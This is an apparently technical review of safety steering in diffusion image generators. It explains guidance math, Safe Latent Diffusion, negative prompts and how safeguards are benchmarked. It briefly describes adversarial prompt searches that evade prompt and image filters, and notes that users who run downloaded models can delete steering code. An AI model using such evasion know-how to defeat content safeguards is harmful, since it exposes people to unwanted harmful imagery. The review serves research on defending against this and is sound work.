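# Safety filtering by classifier guidance in image and video generators

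## How diffusion models make images, and where a safeguard can act

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image or video remains. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, works this way. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image use flow matching, a closely related method. All of them learn from huge collections of captioned images, which include much that no public service would want to generate. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on more than 2.3 billion image-text pairs from the web without removing the images that the dataset's own labels marked as possibly inappropriate, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023).

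One safeguard is safety guidance, or steering, which means any change made during sampling (the run of the trained model that produces one output) to push that output away from harmful content without altering the trained model. Whether steering works depends a good deal on what happens during sampling, so this section explains that process first.

### From noise to a picture

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling a picture. Take an image x₀, draw some random noise ε, and blend them:

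xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε

The numbers aₜ and bₜ follow a fixed schedule, and their squares add up to one. At small t the blend is nearly all picture, and by the last step it is almost pure noise. The network receives the blend and the step number and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise on random pictures at random steps. This objective is the same whatever a picture shows, so the network learns to denoise pornography the same way it learns to denoise landscapes.

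Sampling runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small part of it and adds back a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and found that large features appear first and details last. Current safety experiments often use 50 steps. If a safeguard starts late, the composition may already be settled.

The score is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, so it points towards small changes that make the image more probable. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to generate images by adding noise slowly, then removing it by following estimated scores. The predicted noise is approximately −bₜ times the score, so subtracting it also moves the image in the direction of higher probability.

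Adding a second gradient to the score at every step can steer the sampler. Adding two log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the sampler drifts towards images that are likely under both. The second gradient can come from anything that supplies a direction, including a measure of how safe the image is.

### Latents, prompts and classifier-free guidance

Running diffusion directly on pixels is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that producing 50,000 samples from a strong pixel-based model took about five days on one high-end graphics processor. To reduce this time, they use an encoder to compress each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion runs entirely on latents, and a decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture in a single pass. Stable Diffusion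 works this way. In such models xₜ is a noisy latent, so any safeguard that needs a picture must run the decoder first.

The prompt enters separately, through a text encoder that converts the words into a list of vectors called the text embedding. The denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention, which lets each region of the image draw on the words most relevant to it. A safeguard can also steer generation by changing the embedding. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the embedding during sampling instead of adjusting the latent directly.

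To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, nearly every text-to-image system adds classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the text goes missing at random, typically one time in ten, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. During sampling the system makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

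ε̃ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + s·[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

Here c is the text embedding and ∅ stands for a blank prompt. The first term, the prediction without text, leads towards a plausible image of any subject. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, a direction towards images that match it. The scale s sets how far to go in that direction. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1 it goes past that prediction, which ties the image more closely to the text and, as Lai, Song and colleagues note in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), usually reduces variety.

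Papers use different notation for this rule, which can cause mistakes when copying a setting. Ho and Salimans write it as (1 + w)·ε(xₜ, c) − w·ε(xₜ, ∅), so s = 1 + w. A scale of s = 7.5, a usual value for Stable Diffusion, is therefore w = 6.5.

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) amplifies whatever the prompt describes. A scale of 7.5 strengthens a prompt for gore as much as a harmless one. The guidance formula can also take the embedding of a text that names a harm, and subtracting the resulting term steers the image away from that harm. Safe Latent Diffusion uses this method, called negative guidance.

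### Why a safeguard needs the clean estimate

Even a good nudity detector cannot steer sampling directly if it was trained only on finished photographs. Halfway through sampling, the generator has only a noisy latent, and an ordinary classifier gives no meaningful direction on noisy input, as Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*.

One solution is to train a special classifier on noisy images at every noise level. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) did this in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. It works, but it means a new training run for every harm, and the task gets hard where the noise is heavy. The cheaper way round is a line of algebra. The blending equation relates the noisy latent, the noise and the clean image. The sampler has the first and the network predicts the second, so one can solve for the third:

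x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ·ε(xₜ, c)) / aₜ

This is the clean estimate, the model's prediction, made at an intermediate step, of the finished image. Flow-matching models have their own version, x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v, where v is the velocity the network predicts instead of noise and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The safeguard decodes the estimate into a picture and runs the detector on it. It then computes how small changes to xₜ would change the detector's output, and nudges xₜ in the safer direction. Computing this effect requires passing back through the decoder and usually the whole denoising network at every step where the safeguard acts, which accounts for most of the extra computation in these methods.

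The clean estimate approximates the average of all the finished images that the current noise could still become, so it is blurry early in sampling. Any error in the predicted noise is also multiplied by bₜ/aₜ in the estimate. This factor falls during sampling, from about 10 when aₜ is 0.1 to about 1.7 when aₜ is 0.5. A safeguard that acts early therefore has to rely on a poor estimate, but by the time the estimate improves, the image is harder to change.

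The blurry early estimates seem to carry enough information to be useful. In *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) could recognise particular people in the clean estimates by step 10 of 50-step runs. They also scored estimates for nudity using off-the-shelf CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, and an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The average scores for safe and unsafe prompts separated early in the run. This is encouraging, but a safeguard has to work on individual images, and many of these can be ambiguous even when averages over a set of 100 prompts separate cleanly.

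### Four places to put a safeguard

A builder can screen the prompt, intervene in the sampling steps, change the model's weights beforehand, or check the finished image.

| Place | What it has to go on | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The words alone, before any picture exists | Whoever runs the software |
| The sampling steps | The prompt, the half-formed picture and the network's internal signals | Whoever runs the software |
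| The weights | Nothing about the current request, since the change comes before it | Nobody with a setting; someone who holds the weights could train the concept back in |
| The finished image | The whole picture, after all the computing is done | Whoever runs the software |

When a company hosts a model, it runs the software, and users can't turn off the safeguards. People who download a model run the software themselves, so they can. Schramowski and colleagues came across a case of this with Stable Diffusion, which ships with a filter on finished images. On a public website that offered the model, they tried prompts whose results the filter would withhold, and the site delivered the images, apparently without restriction. Steering code is as easy to delete as a filter. On downloaded models it protects people who want protection, so the argument for it as a barrier against misuse applies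 mainly to hosted services.

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer readily produces a chosen concept. Its main attraction is that it is the only safeguard that stays with the model file when the file is copied. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that filters leave everything the model has learned in place, and steering does too.

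Checking the prompt takes the least computation but is the least informative. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on eight collections of risky prompts and five image generators, with each detector set to flag 5% of harmless prompts by mistake. A standard text classifier caught about 25% of the risky prompts. Its results were identical for all five generators because it reads only the prompt. The paper proposes a detector that compares the generator's internal activity with and without the prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. CFG already computes both versions. This detector caught between 92% and 96% of the risky prompts, depending on the generator.

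That gap is probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues were testing their own method and counted prompts as risky based on the collection they came from, whether or not they would have produced a harmful image. Some of those prompts sound innocent, which puts a classifier that sees only the text at a disadvantage. The direction of the result still makes sense, since harm often isn't apparent from a prompt's wording. The problem is worse in video, where individually harmless prompts can combine to produce an unsafe clip. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to look beyond prompt filters.

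Their detector halts the run rather than steering it, which cuts the time spent on a blocked request by more than 60%. A safeguard in the sampling steps can therefore refuse a request or redirect it, and some systems do both. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, rejects the worst prompts outright and edits the text embeddings of doubtful ones to try to get a safe picture. It then checks a clean estimate of the image partway through sampling and stops the run if the edit has failed. A filter on finished images has the best evidence, but it can only release the picture or withhold it.

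### Where guidance came from, and what it guards against

Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, introduced classifier guidance in 2021 to make diffusion models' images as sharp as those from the leading image generators of the time. They added the gradient of their noise-trained classifier to each sampling step and found that increasing the gradient's strength improved the images' fidelity but reduced their variety.

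Ho and Salimans, at Google, removed the classifier in their 2022 paper, after a short workshop version the year before. One of their reasons was that following a classifier's gradient closely resembles an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes to an input that change the classifier's output. They suspected that guided images might score well on classifier-based measures of quality for this reason. The concern is more serious for safety, because steering with a nudity detector could in principle produce images that pass the detector and still show nudity.

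In November 2022, Schramowski and colleagues released Safe Latent Diffusion, which was the first method to use CFG for safety. It steers image generation away from a written description of the harm.

Research since then has concentrated on a few harms, chiefly nudity. Of the eight prompt collections that Li and colleagues used, six concern nudity and two concern violence. Na and colleagues tested nudity, violence and the imitation of artists' styles. Real people's likenesses are a more recent concern. Tan and colleagues test for them and cite the backlash after which X moved to stop its Grok model from undressing people in photographs. *InGuard* adds protected cartoon characters, such as SpongeBob. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also names hate imagery and drug paraphernalia as harms, but these are tested much less. A method's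 success rate on nudity is weak evidence of how well it blocks gore, and even weaker evidence of how well it blocks a politician's face.

A safeguard that stops users from getting unsafe images by accident may not stop users who deliberately try to get them. Attackers have already used automated search to find odd strings of text that get past both prompt filters and image filters. Steering has an advantage against these attacks because it can respond to the image as it forms, however strange the prompt. But steering depends on a signal, and an attacker who knows which signal it uses can target it, so builders need to know whether steering still works when someone is trying to defeat it.

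## Defining harmful imagery and measuring whether it is gone

Testing a safeguard requires defining what must not appear, collecting prompts that tend to produce it, and choosing how to check the images. These choices can change the result substantially. For example, reported results differ for *SAFREE* (2024), a safeguard that edits the text embedding to remove whatever resembles a list of unsafe words. On the same 79 prompts designed to produce nudity, Tan and colleagues found nudity in about 9% of images generated with SAFREE, while *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports 28%.

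### What must not appear

Most papers start from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. Its definition of harm comes from a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski and colleagues narrowed this to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

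To find prompts, they searched Lexica, a public collection of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords related to these categories. They kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each keyword, which left 4,703 after they removed duplicates. Lexica matches a search term to the picture, not to the prompt, so many of these prompts sound harmless. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only about 1.5% of them as toxic, but unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss most of the risk.

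Any list of harmful concepts reflects the norms of the people who wrote it. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that I2P covers only certain concepts and may not reflect how other people would judge the same images. They also note that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. Even the definition of "nudity" varies between papers. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, whereas Na and colleagues also counted exposed female breasts.

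Schramowski and colleagues also worry that the same technique could be used to censor a generator, and they urge anyone who uses their method to state openly what it suppresses. Disclosure matters more for steering than for filters because users can see when a filter refuses a request, but a steered picture looks like any other, and nobody outside the company can tell what it would have shown without steering.

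Li, Shi and colleagues propose a newer list in *T2ISafety*. They criticise I2P for using raw prompts with no quality control, and they draw their own 44 categories from regulations, including the EU's AI Act, and from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Midjourney and Google. The categories extend to identity documents, public figures, intellectual property and fairness. This list is probably more useful to a company that has to comply with those rules, but it lets lawmakers and the companies themselves decide what counts as harmful.

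An average over a prompt list can also hide who appears in the harmful images. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all the countries. A safeguard that halved both rates would look effective overall, but the rate for Japan would still be more than twice the average.

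### Automatic judges and their mistakes

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per I2P prompt, or about 47,000 for each setting they tried. Nobody checks that many by hand, so nearly all published numbers come from automated scoring.

Papers usually detect nudity with NudeNet, an open-source tool. One version returns a single probability that a picture contains nudity, and another draws boxes around body parts and labels the exposed ones. For a wider range of harms, many papers use Q16, a classifier built on CLIP. More recent papers use vision-language models.

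All of these make mistakes, some of them large. Schramowski and colleagues, who combined Q16 with NudeNet, warn that Q16 flags some unobjectionable images. They put its false positive rate at roughly 9%, which is what their strongest setting scored on I2P. A safeguard that scores 9% on this test could therefore be close to perfect, and its score could be hard to distinguish from that of a better one.

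Vision-language models were not reliable either when Li, Shi and colleagues tested them against human labels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on three outside collections of images, and 0.47 on the team's own toxicity images, where it also had to name the right category. GPT-4o is now an old model and its successors probably do better, but a second finding may last longer. One specialist classifier scored 0.94 on the data its developers had built it for but only 0.50 and 0.18 on two other collections, which suggests that a classifier that works well on one kind of image may be close to useless on another.

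Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, also object that NudeNet flags people in swimwear and sports clothes, and that it passes as safe any image a safeguard has reduced to coloured noise, because noise contains no body parts. Researchers usually miss the second problem because they measure image quality on harmless prompts and safety on harmful ones, so they never check whether the images from harmful prompts still show anything sensible.

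Their answer is to have a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, sort each image into one of four classes:

- **Safe:** no nudity.
- **Partial:** some exposure, short of full nudity.
- **Full:** explicit nudity.
- **Not relevant:** the image has collapsed or no longer has anything to do with the prompt.

The fourth class, "not relevant", helps in interpreting low nudity rates. Kil and colleagues tested several safeguards on Ring-A-Bell, a fixed list of adversarial prompts built to draw harmful images out of a protected model. NudeNet flagged only 11% of the images from RECE, a concept erasure method. Qwen3-VL found no full nudity in them but classified 46% as "not relevant".

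Kil and colleagues' own method, which steers with a classifier that works on noisy latents, scores much better under this scheme than under NudeNet. NudeNet flagged 69.6% of the method's Ring-A-Bell images, slightly more than the 68.4% it flagged with no safeguard, so the method shows no benefit by that measure. Kil and colleagues count both "safe" and "partial" as success, and on that basis Qwen3-VL's labels give their method a success rate of 84%, against 22% for the unprotected model.

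The results depend heavily on how the "partial" class is counted, since it holds 44% of their images. If only "safe" counts, their method gets 39% and SAFREE gets 58%. A children's app would reject "partial" images that an adult art service might accept, so anyone using these figures should decide which classes are acceptable before looking at the totals. It would also help if people who aren't proposing a safeguard in the same paper applied the scheme.

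### What the scores count

Once a judge has labelled the images, papers summarize the labels as an attack success rate or its complement, the defense success rate. They also report scores that measure how much the safeguard has damaged the generator.

| Score | What it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Images judged harmful, divided by all images; lower is better | How severe the harm is, and whether the remaining images are any use |
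| Defense success rate | One minus the ASR; higher is better | The same things |
| FID | The distance between two sets of images, using features from an image-recognition network; lower is better | Whether any single image matches its prompt |
| CLIP score | How closely CLIP's embedding of an image matches that of its text; higher is better | Visual flaws; on a harmful prompt, a working safeguard ought to lower it |
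| LPIPS | The perceptual difference between two images, here with and without the safeguard; lower means less change | Whether the part that changed was the harmful part |

An ASR is also a poor guide to what one person will see. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that someone who tries 25 I2P prompts on unprotected Stable Diffusion should expect at least one to return a batch in which 96% of the images are inappropriate.

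Papers that use the same benchmark can report scores on different scales. For I2P, Schramowski and colleagues report the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flags. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) instead counts exposed body parts, so one picture can count several times. It reports a total of 646 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 18 and 23 for other recent methods, and 15 for its own method. Its lead over the closest of those methods is small, at three body parts over 4,703 prompts.

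Na and colleagues report "prior preservation", which is one minus LPIPS, on the adversarial prompts. A perfect score would mean that the safeguard had left the original nude picture unchanged, so the score is informative only next to a defense success rate, which is how they present it.

FID causes the most confusion because papers compute it against different reference images. Tan and colleagues compare a safeguard's images with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. *SAFREE* and Kil and colleagues compare them with images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first comparison measures realism, and a safeguard can score better than the unprotected model. The second measures how much the safeguard has changed the output, for better or worse.

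SAFREE's FID is therefore 23.5 in Tan and colleagues' results and 36.4 in its own paper. It is 9.0 in Kil and colleagues' results, even though they also compare with the unprotected model's images. The number of images may explain part of this, since Tan and colleagues' CLIP-steered method has an FID of 20.7 with 30,000 images and 74.9 with 1,000. FID values from different papers are hardly comparable.

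FID scores don't match people's preferences very well. Schramowski and colleagues found that FID worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 at their strongest safety setting, but about 64% of judgements in their user study rated the images at that setting as at least as good as the originals.

### Why the results for SAFREE disagree

Five papers give an ASR for SAFREE on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. The table converts Na and colleagues' defense success rates to ASR.

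| Source | Prompts | What counts as harmful | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFREE* | 79 | Not compared here | – | – | 0.114 |
| Tan and colleagues | 79 | NudeNet probability above 0.6 | 0.747 | – | 0.088 |
| Kil and colleagues | 79, judging by the fractions | NudeNet flag | 0.684 | 0.494 to 0.709, by strength | 0.089 |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79 | NudeNet probability above 0.6 | 0.797 | 0.481 | 0.278 |
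| Na and colleagues | 95 | Any of four exposed body parts | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

For SAFREE, Tan and colleagues report a nudity rate of 0.088 and *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 0.278, or about 7 and 22 images out of 79. Both used the same prompts, base model, threshold and 50 sampling steps, so none of these explains the gap of fifteen images. The second set-up seems a little harsher, since the unprotected model also produced more nudity there, but only by about four images.

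A different release of NudeNet could explain the gap, but probably doesn't, because the two papers report nearly the same ASR for SAFREE, 0.590 and 0.601, on another adversarial set, the 1,000 prompts of MMA-Diffusion. A stricter detector should have produced a gap there too. The remaining candidates are the sampler, the random seeds and SAFREE's own settings. *Decoupled Safety Control* used the sampler of Ho, Jain and Abbeel, which adds fresh noise at each step, while Tan and colleagues fixed the seed at 42 unless a dataset specified another. New seeds might easily change the result for a few of the 79 images, but fifteen seems too many for chance alone. No published experiment isolates the cause. Two other papers, including SAFREE's own, report figures close to the lower one, so 0.278 looks like the outlier.

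Studies also disagree about which safeguard works better, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing one. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports that SAFREE performs well ahead of Safe Latent Diffusion, and Kil and colleagues' NudeNet results show the same. Na and colleagues found Safe Latent Diffusion far ahead, with a defense success rate of 0.76 against SAFREE's 0.36.

Na and colleagues attribute their low figure for SAFREE to the prompts. They used the 95 prompts that Ring-A-Bell's creators released, which they describe as more challenging than the 79 that SAFREE's developers selected. They also used the version of NudeNet that labels body parts. Both differences could make SAFREE look worse, but neither obviously explains why Safe Latent Diffusion looks so much better.

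The most likely reason for that is the text Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from. Its developers wrote a general list of 20 harms, including theft, vandalism and cruelty, and nudity is a small part of it. Na and colleagues replaced this list with 17 phrases that are all about sex and nudity. *Decoupled Safety Control* followed the released version of Safe Latent Diffusion, so it probably kept the general list. If so, it compared a safeguard aimed at nudity with one aimed at all 20 harms.

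The strength setting also affects the score. In Kil and colleagues' results, Safe Latent Diffusion's NudeNet figure falls from 0.709 at its weakest setting to 0.494 at its strongest. The claim that SAFREE beats Safe Latent Diffusion therefore means little unless it specifies the word list and the strength.

Tests with the same name can differ in other ways. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) gives three separate results under the name Ring-A-Bell. For another adversarial set, UnlearnDiffAtk, Tan and colleagues used 142 prompts and a NudeNet threshold of 0.45, while *Decoupled Safety Control* used 116 prompts and a threshold of 0.6.

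Copying figures between papers can also introduce errors. Tan and colleagues took their numbers for Safety-Guided Flow, an add-on for existing safeguards, from its original paper, but their row appears to combine results from two different setups. It lists an ASR of 0.051 on Ring-A-Bell and 0.297 on MMA-Diffusion. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, the first figure is for the add-on running on SAFREE, and the second is for the add-on running on Safe Latent Diffusion. With SAFREE, the MMA-Diffusion figure is 0.423.

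### When one detector both steers and grades

Na and colleagues use NudeNet both to steer generation away from nudity and to grade the results. A nude image that NudeNet misses during steering will therefore pass the grading too.

Na and colleagues recognised the problem and regraded their images with a separate classifier from Falcons.ai. Some figures changed, but their method still had a higher success rate than its rivals at similar levels of preservation. The lead is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of NudeNet, although its exact size is less certain.

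For violence, the experiments used CLIP to steer generation and GPT-4o to grade the images, then compared GPT-4o's scores with Q16's. The correlation of 0.943 is less reassuring than it sounds because it compares average scores for whole methods and settings, so it doesn't show that the two judges agree about individual pictures. GPT-4o's prompt also used the question that Q16 is named after, so both judges were applying the same definition. Q16 is also built on CLIP, the model used for steering.

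For nudity, Tan and colleagues avoid using the same model to steer and to grade. They steer with CLIP or the vision-language model InternVL2 and grade with NudeNet. Their tests on the likenesses of real people are weaker, because they steer with an OpenAI CLIP model or InternVL2 and grade with a smaller OpenAI CLIP model. Both CLIP models may well fail to recognise the same altered face that a human would know at once.

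The most thorough check is in *Decoupled Safety Control*, which proposes an add-on that adjusts a safeguard's correction at each step. Five PhD students labelled 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images for each method without knowing which method had made them. NudeNet, Q16 and two vision-language judges, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, graded the same images. The students and all four automatic graders ranked the add-on above Safety-Guided Flow, but the share of images flagged depended on the grader. With Safety-Guided Flow running on Safe Latent Diffusion, NudeNet flagged 30% of the images and the students flagged 44%.

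The same paper compares automatic judges with human labels on CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm. When the add-on ran on SAFREE, harmful images fell by 42% to 46% according to the three automatic judges, but by only 18% according to the human labels. When it ran on Safe Latent Diffusion, the automatic judges underestimated the fall, at 23% to 28% compared with 35% from the human labels. In both cases the automatic judges' results were close to one another but far from the human result, so adding another classifier is a poor substitute for having people label a sample of the images.

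## Steering with the model's own idea of harm

The detectors that grade a generator's images can also steer it, but the earliest safeguards did not use them. A model that can generate harmful content on request has already learned what that content looks like, so a safeguard can use the model itself to find the direction toward the content and steer generation the opposite way.

### The negative prompt

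Image generators handle the word "without" poorly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s without a mustache, which almost always produces a man with a mustache. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion therefore accept a second text, the negative prompt, which lists what to leave out of the picture.

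In classifier-free guidance (CFG), the negative prompt takes the place of the blank prompt. Write h for the text that names the harm, and leave out xₜ, which all the predictions share:

ε̃ = ε(h) + s·[ε(c) − ε(h)]

Rearranging the terms shows how strong the push is:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s·[ε(c) − ε(∅)] − (s − 1)·[ε(h) − ε(∅)]

The first two terms are ordinary CFG. The last term pushes away from the harm with strength s − 1, which is 6.5 at the usual scale of s = 7.5. This requires no extra computation, since the system still makes two predictions per step.

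This method offers little control. Its strength depends on the scale chosen for the prompt, and it acts on the whole picture at every step, even when the picture contains nothing harmful. Schramowski and colleagues add that users rely on negative prompts for their own purposes and could no longer do so if the safeguard took up the negative prompt.

Papers use "negative prompting" for slightly different formulas. *Concept Removal Guidance* uses it to mean subtracting a fixed multiple of ε(h) − ε(∅) from ε(c). The formulas share a direction but differ in strength, so results may not be comparable across papers.

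### Safe Latent Diffusion, step by step

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) tries to push only where the picture is heading towards the harm. At each step the network makes three predictions: one with a blank prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with the list of 20 harms. That is half as much network computation again as CFG. The sampler combines them like this:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s·[ε(c) − ε(∅) − γ], where γ = μ·[ε(h) − ε(∅)]

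The weight μ has a separate value for each element of the latent (16,384 in standard Stable Diffusion). It depends on the gap d = ε(c) − ε(h) at that element. If d is at or above a threshold λ, the weight is 0, because the predictions for the prompt and the harm seem to point in different directions. Below the threshold, the weight is |d| times a safety scale S, capped at 1.

The paper's equation and the pseudo-code in its appendix don't match this description. Both give the weight as max(1, S·|d|), which would make 1 the smallest active weight instead of the largest. But according to the accompanying text, the weight is clipped to avoid spoiling the image, and MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the publicly released pipeline, caps it at 1. The equation should therefore be min(1, S·|d|).

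The difference is large. With the Strong setting, which has a scale of 2,000 and a threshold of 0.025, four example gaps give these weights:

| Gap d | S·\|d\| | Weight in the code | Weight from the printed equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

In both the paper and the code, the threshold applies to the signed gap, so a gap of 0.05 switches the push off while a gap of −0.05 gets the full push, as the last two rows show. It's hard to see why the sign should matter, since the two predictions disagree by the same amount in both cases. In the Weak setting, where the threshold is 0, the push acts only on elements with a negative gap.

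Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, object that SLD's weight grows with the gap. They argue that the push should be strongest when the gap is small, because the prompt's prediction then resembles the prediction for harm. They are right about the direction, but it matters less than they imply because the weight is capped. In the Strong setting, the weight reaches 1 at a gap of only 0.0005 and stays there up to the threshold.

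Two more parts control the timing. During a warm-up of several steps, the sampler computes the safety term but doesn't apply it, so that the prompt can settle the composition first. Momentum then strengthens a push that keeps pointing the same way. The sampler keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share of it to the current one:

γₜ = μ·[ε(h) − ε(∅)] + m·νₜ, and νₜ₊₁ = β·νₜ + (1 − β)·γₜ

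The average builds up during the warm-up, so the first push the sampler applies is already strong. If the basic push stayed constant, momentum would eventually multiply it by 1/(1 − m), which is 2 in the Strong setting. Momentum can therefore raise the push above the level that the weight's cap of 1 would otherwise allow.

### Four settings and their results

Schramowski and colleagues chose four combinations of these numbers and tested each on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

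| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale S | Threshold λ | Momentum m | β | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |

In the paper's examples, the Weak setting removes splashes of blood but leaves serious injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. Medium tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings in something closer to a dress.

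Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD works better than negative prompting, but their figures support this only for the Strong and Max settings. Medium does no better than a negative prompt, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists Medium's values as the defaults. Someone who turns SLD on without choosing a setting therefore gets about the same protection as from a negative prompt, though probably with smaller changes to the picture.

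Max also behaves much like a negative prompt, as Schramowski and colleagues point out. This is because its threshold of 1 and scale of 5,000 give nearly every element the full weight. If every element got the full weight and there were no momentum, the formula would reduce to ε(∅) + s·[ε(c) − ε(h)], which differs from the negative prompt's formula only in its first term. Momentum is therefore the main thing Max adds, and it may account for much of the improvement from 18% to 9%, but no experiment in the paper isolates its effect.

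The 9% is also roughly the judge's false positive rate. These 2022 results come from a model that is now very old, and they mainly show that the approach could work.

Two other results from the same paper have held up better. Stability AI trained its next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data with the sexual images filtered out, yet Q16 or NudeNet still flagged 29% of the images it made from I2P's sexual prompts. For version 1.4, which had no such filtering, SLD at Max cut that share from 35% to 6%. On this test, steering a model trained on sexual images worked better than filtering those images out of the training data.

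SLD also narrowed the gap between countries in the "[country] body" test. In the Strong setting, the share of nude images for Japan fell to 12%, close to the new average of about 9%. Some bias remained, since countries with more nude images before steering still tended to have more afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

The single list of 20 harms is a weak point. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computes a separate safety direction for each category of harm and finds that these directions are inconsistent with one another across many prompts and steps. One text that covers hate, theft and nudity gives a compromise direction, which may not point away from any of them very well. Builders can replace the text. The pipeline also returns the text it used with each image, which makes it easier to disclose what a service suppresses.

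### Weighting the push by the probability of harm

Koulischer and colleagues identify a more basic problem with simply reversing CFG. Ordinary guidance pulls hardest when the image is far from what the prompt describes, as it should. Reversed guidance also pushes hardest when the image is far from the harmful content, where no push is needed, and weakest when the image is close to it.

Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), starts from the distribution that the sampler ought to draw from. This is the model's usual distribution with each image weighted by the probability that it is *not* harmful, or p(x)·(1 − p(h|x)). Taking the gradient of the logarithm and converting it to predicted noise gives:

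ε̃ = ε(∅) − λ₀·[p / (1 − p)]·[ε(h) − ε(∅)]

Here p is the estimated probability that the current noisy image is becoming one that shows the harm, and λ₀ sets the overall strength. For a text-to-image model, ε(c) replaces ε(∅). The push has the same direction as before, but its weight is now λ₀ times the odds of harm, p/(1 − p). With λ₀ at 1, the weight is about 0.01 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%.

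DNG estimates p without a classifier. It begins with a low guess, and after each step it checks which prediction came closer to the latent that the sampler actually reached:

log p ← log p − (‖x − m(h)‖² − ‖x − m(∅)‖²) / 2σ²

Here m(h) and m(∅) are the mean next latents the model predicts with and without the harm text, and σ² is the variance of the noise added in the step. If the prediction with the harm text was more accurate, p rises. In practice the method also shrinks the difference, adds a small offset and keeps p between fixed limits. Because the formula divides by σ², it doesn't apply directly to deterministic samplers, which add no noise.

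The main evidence comes from CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time, using a second model trained only on that class to supply the push away from it. For all four removed classes shown, at high levels of removal, DNG kept the other classes better balanced and the images closer to real ones than a constant push or SLD.

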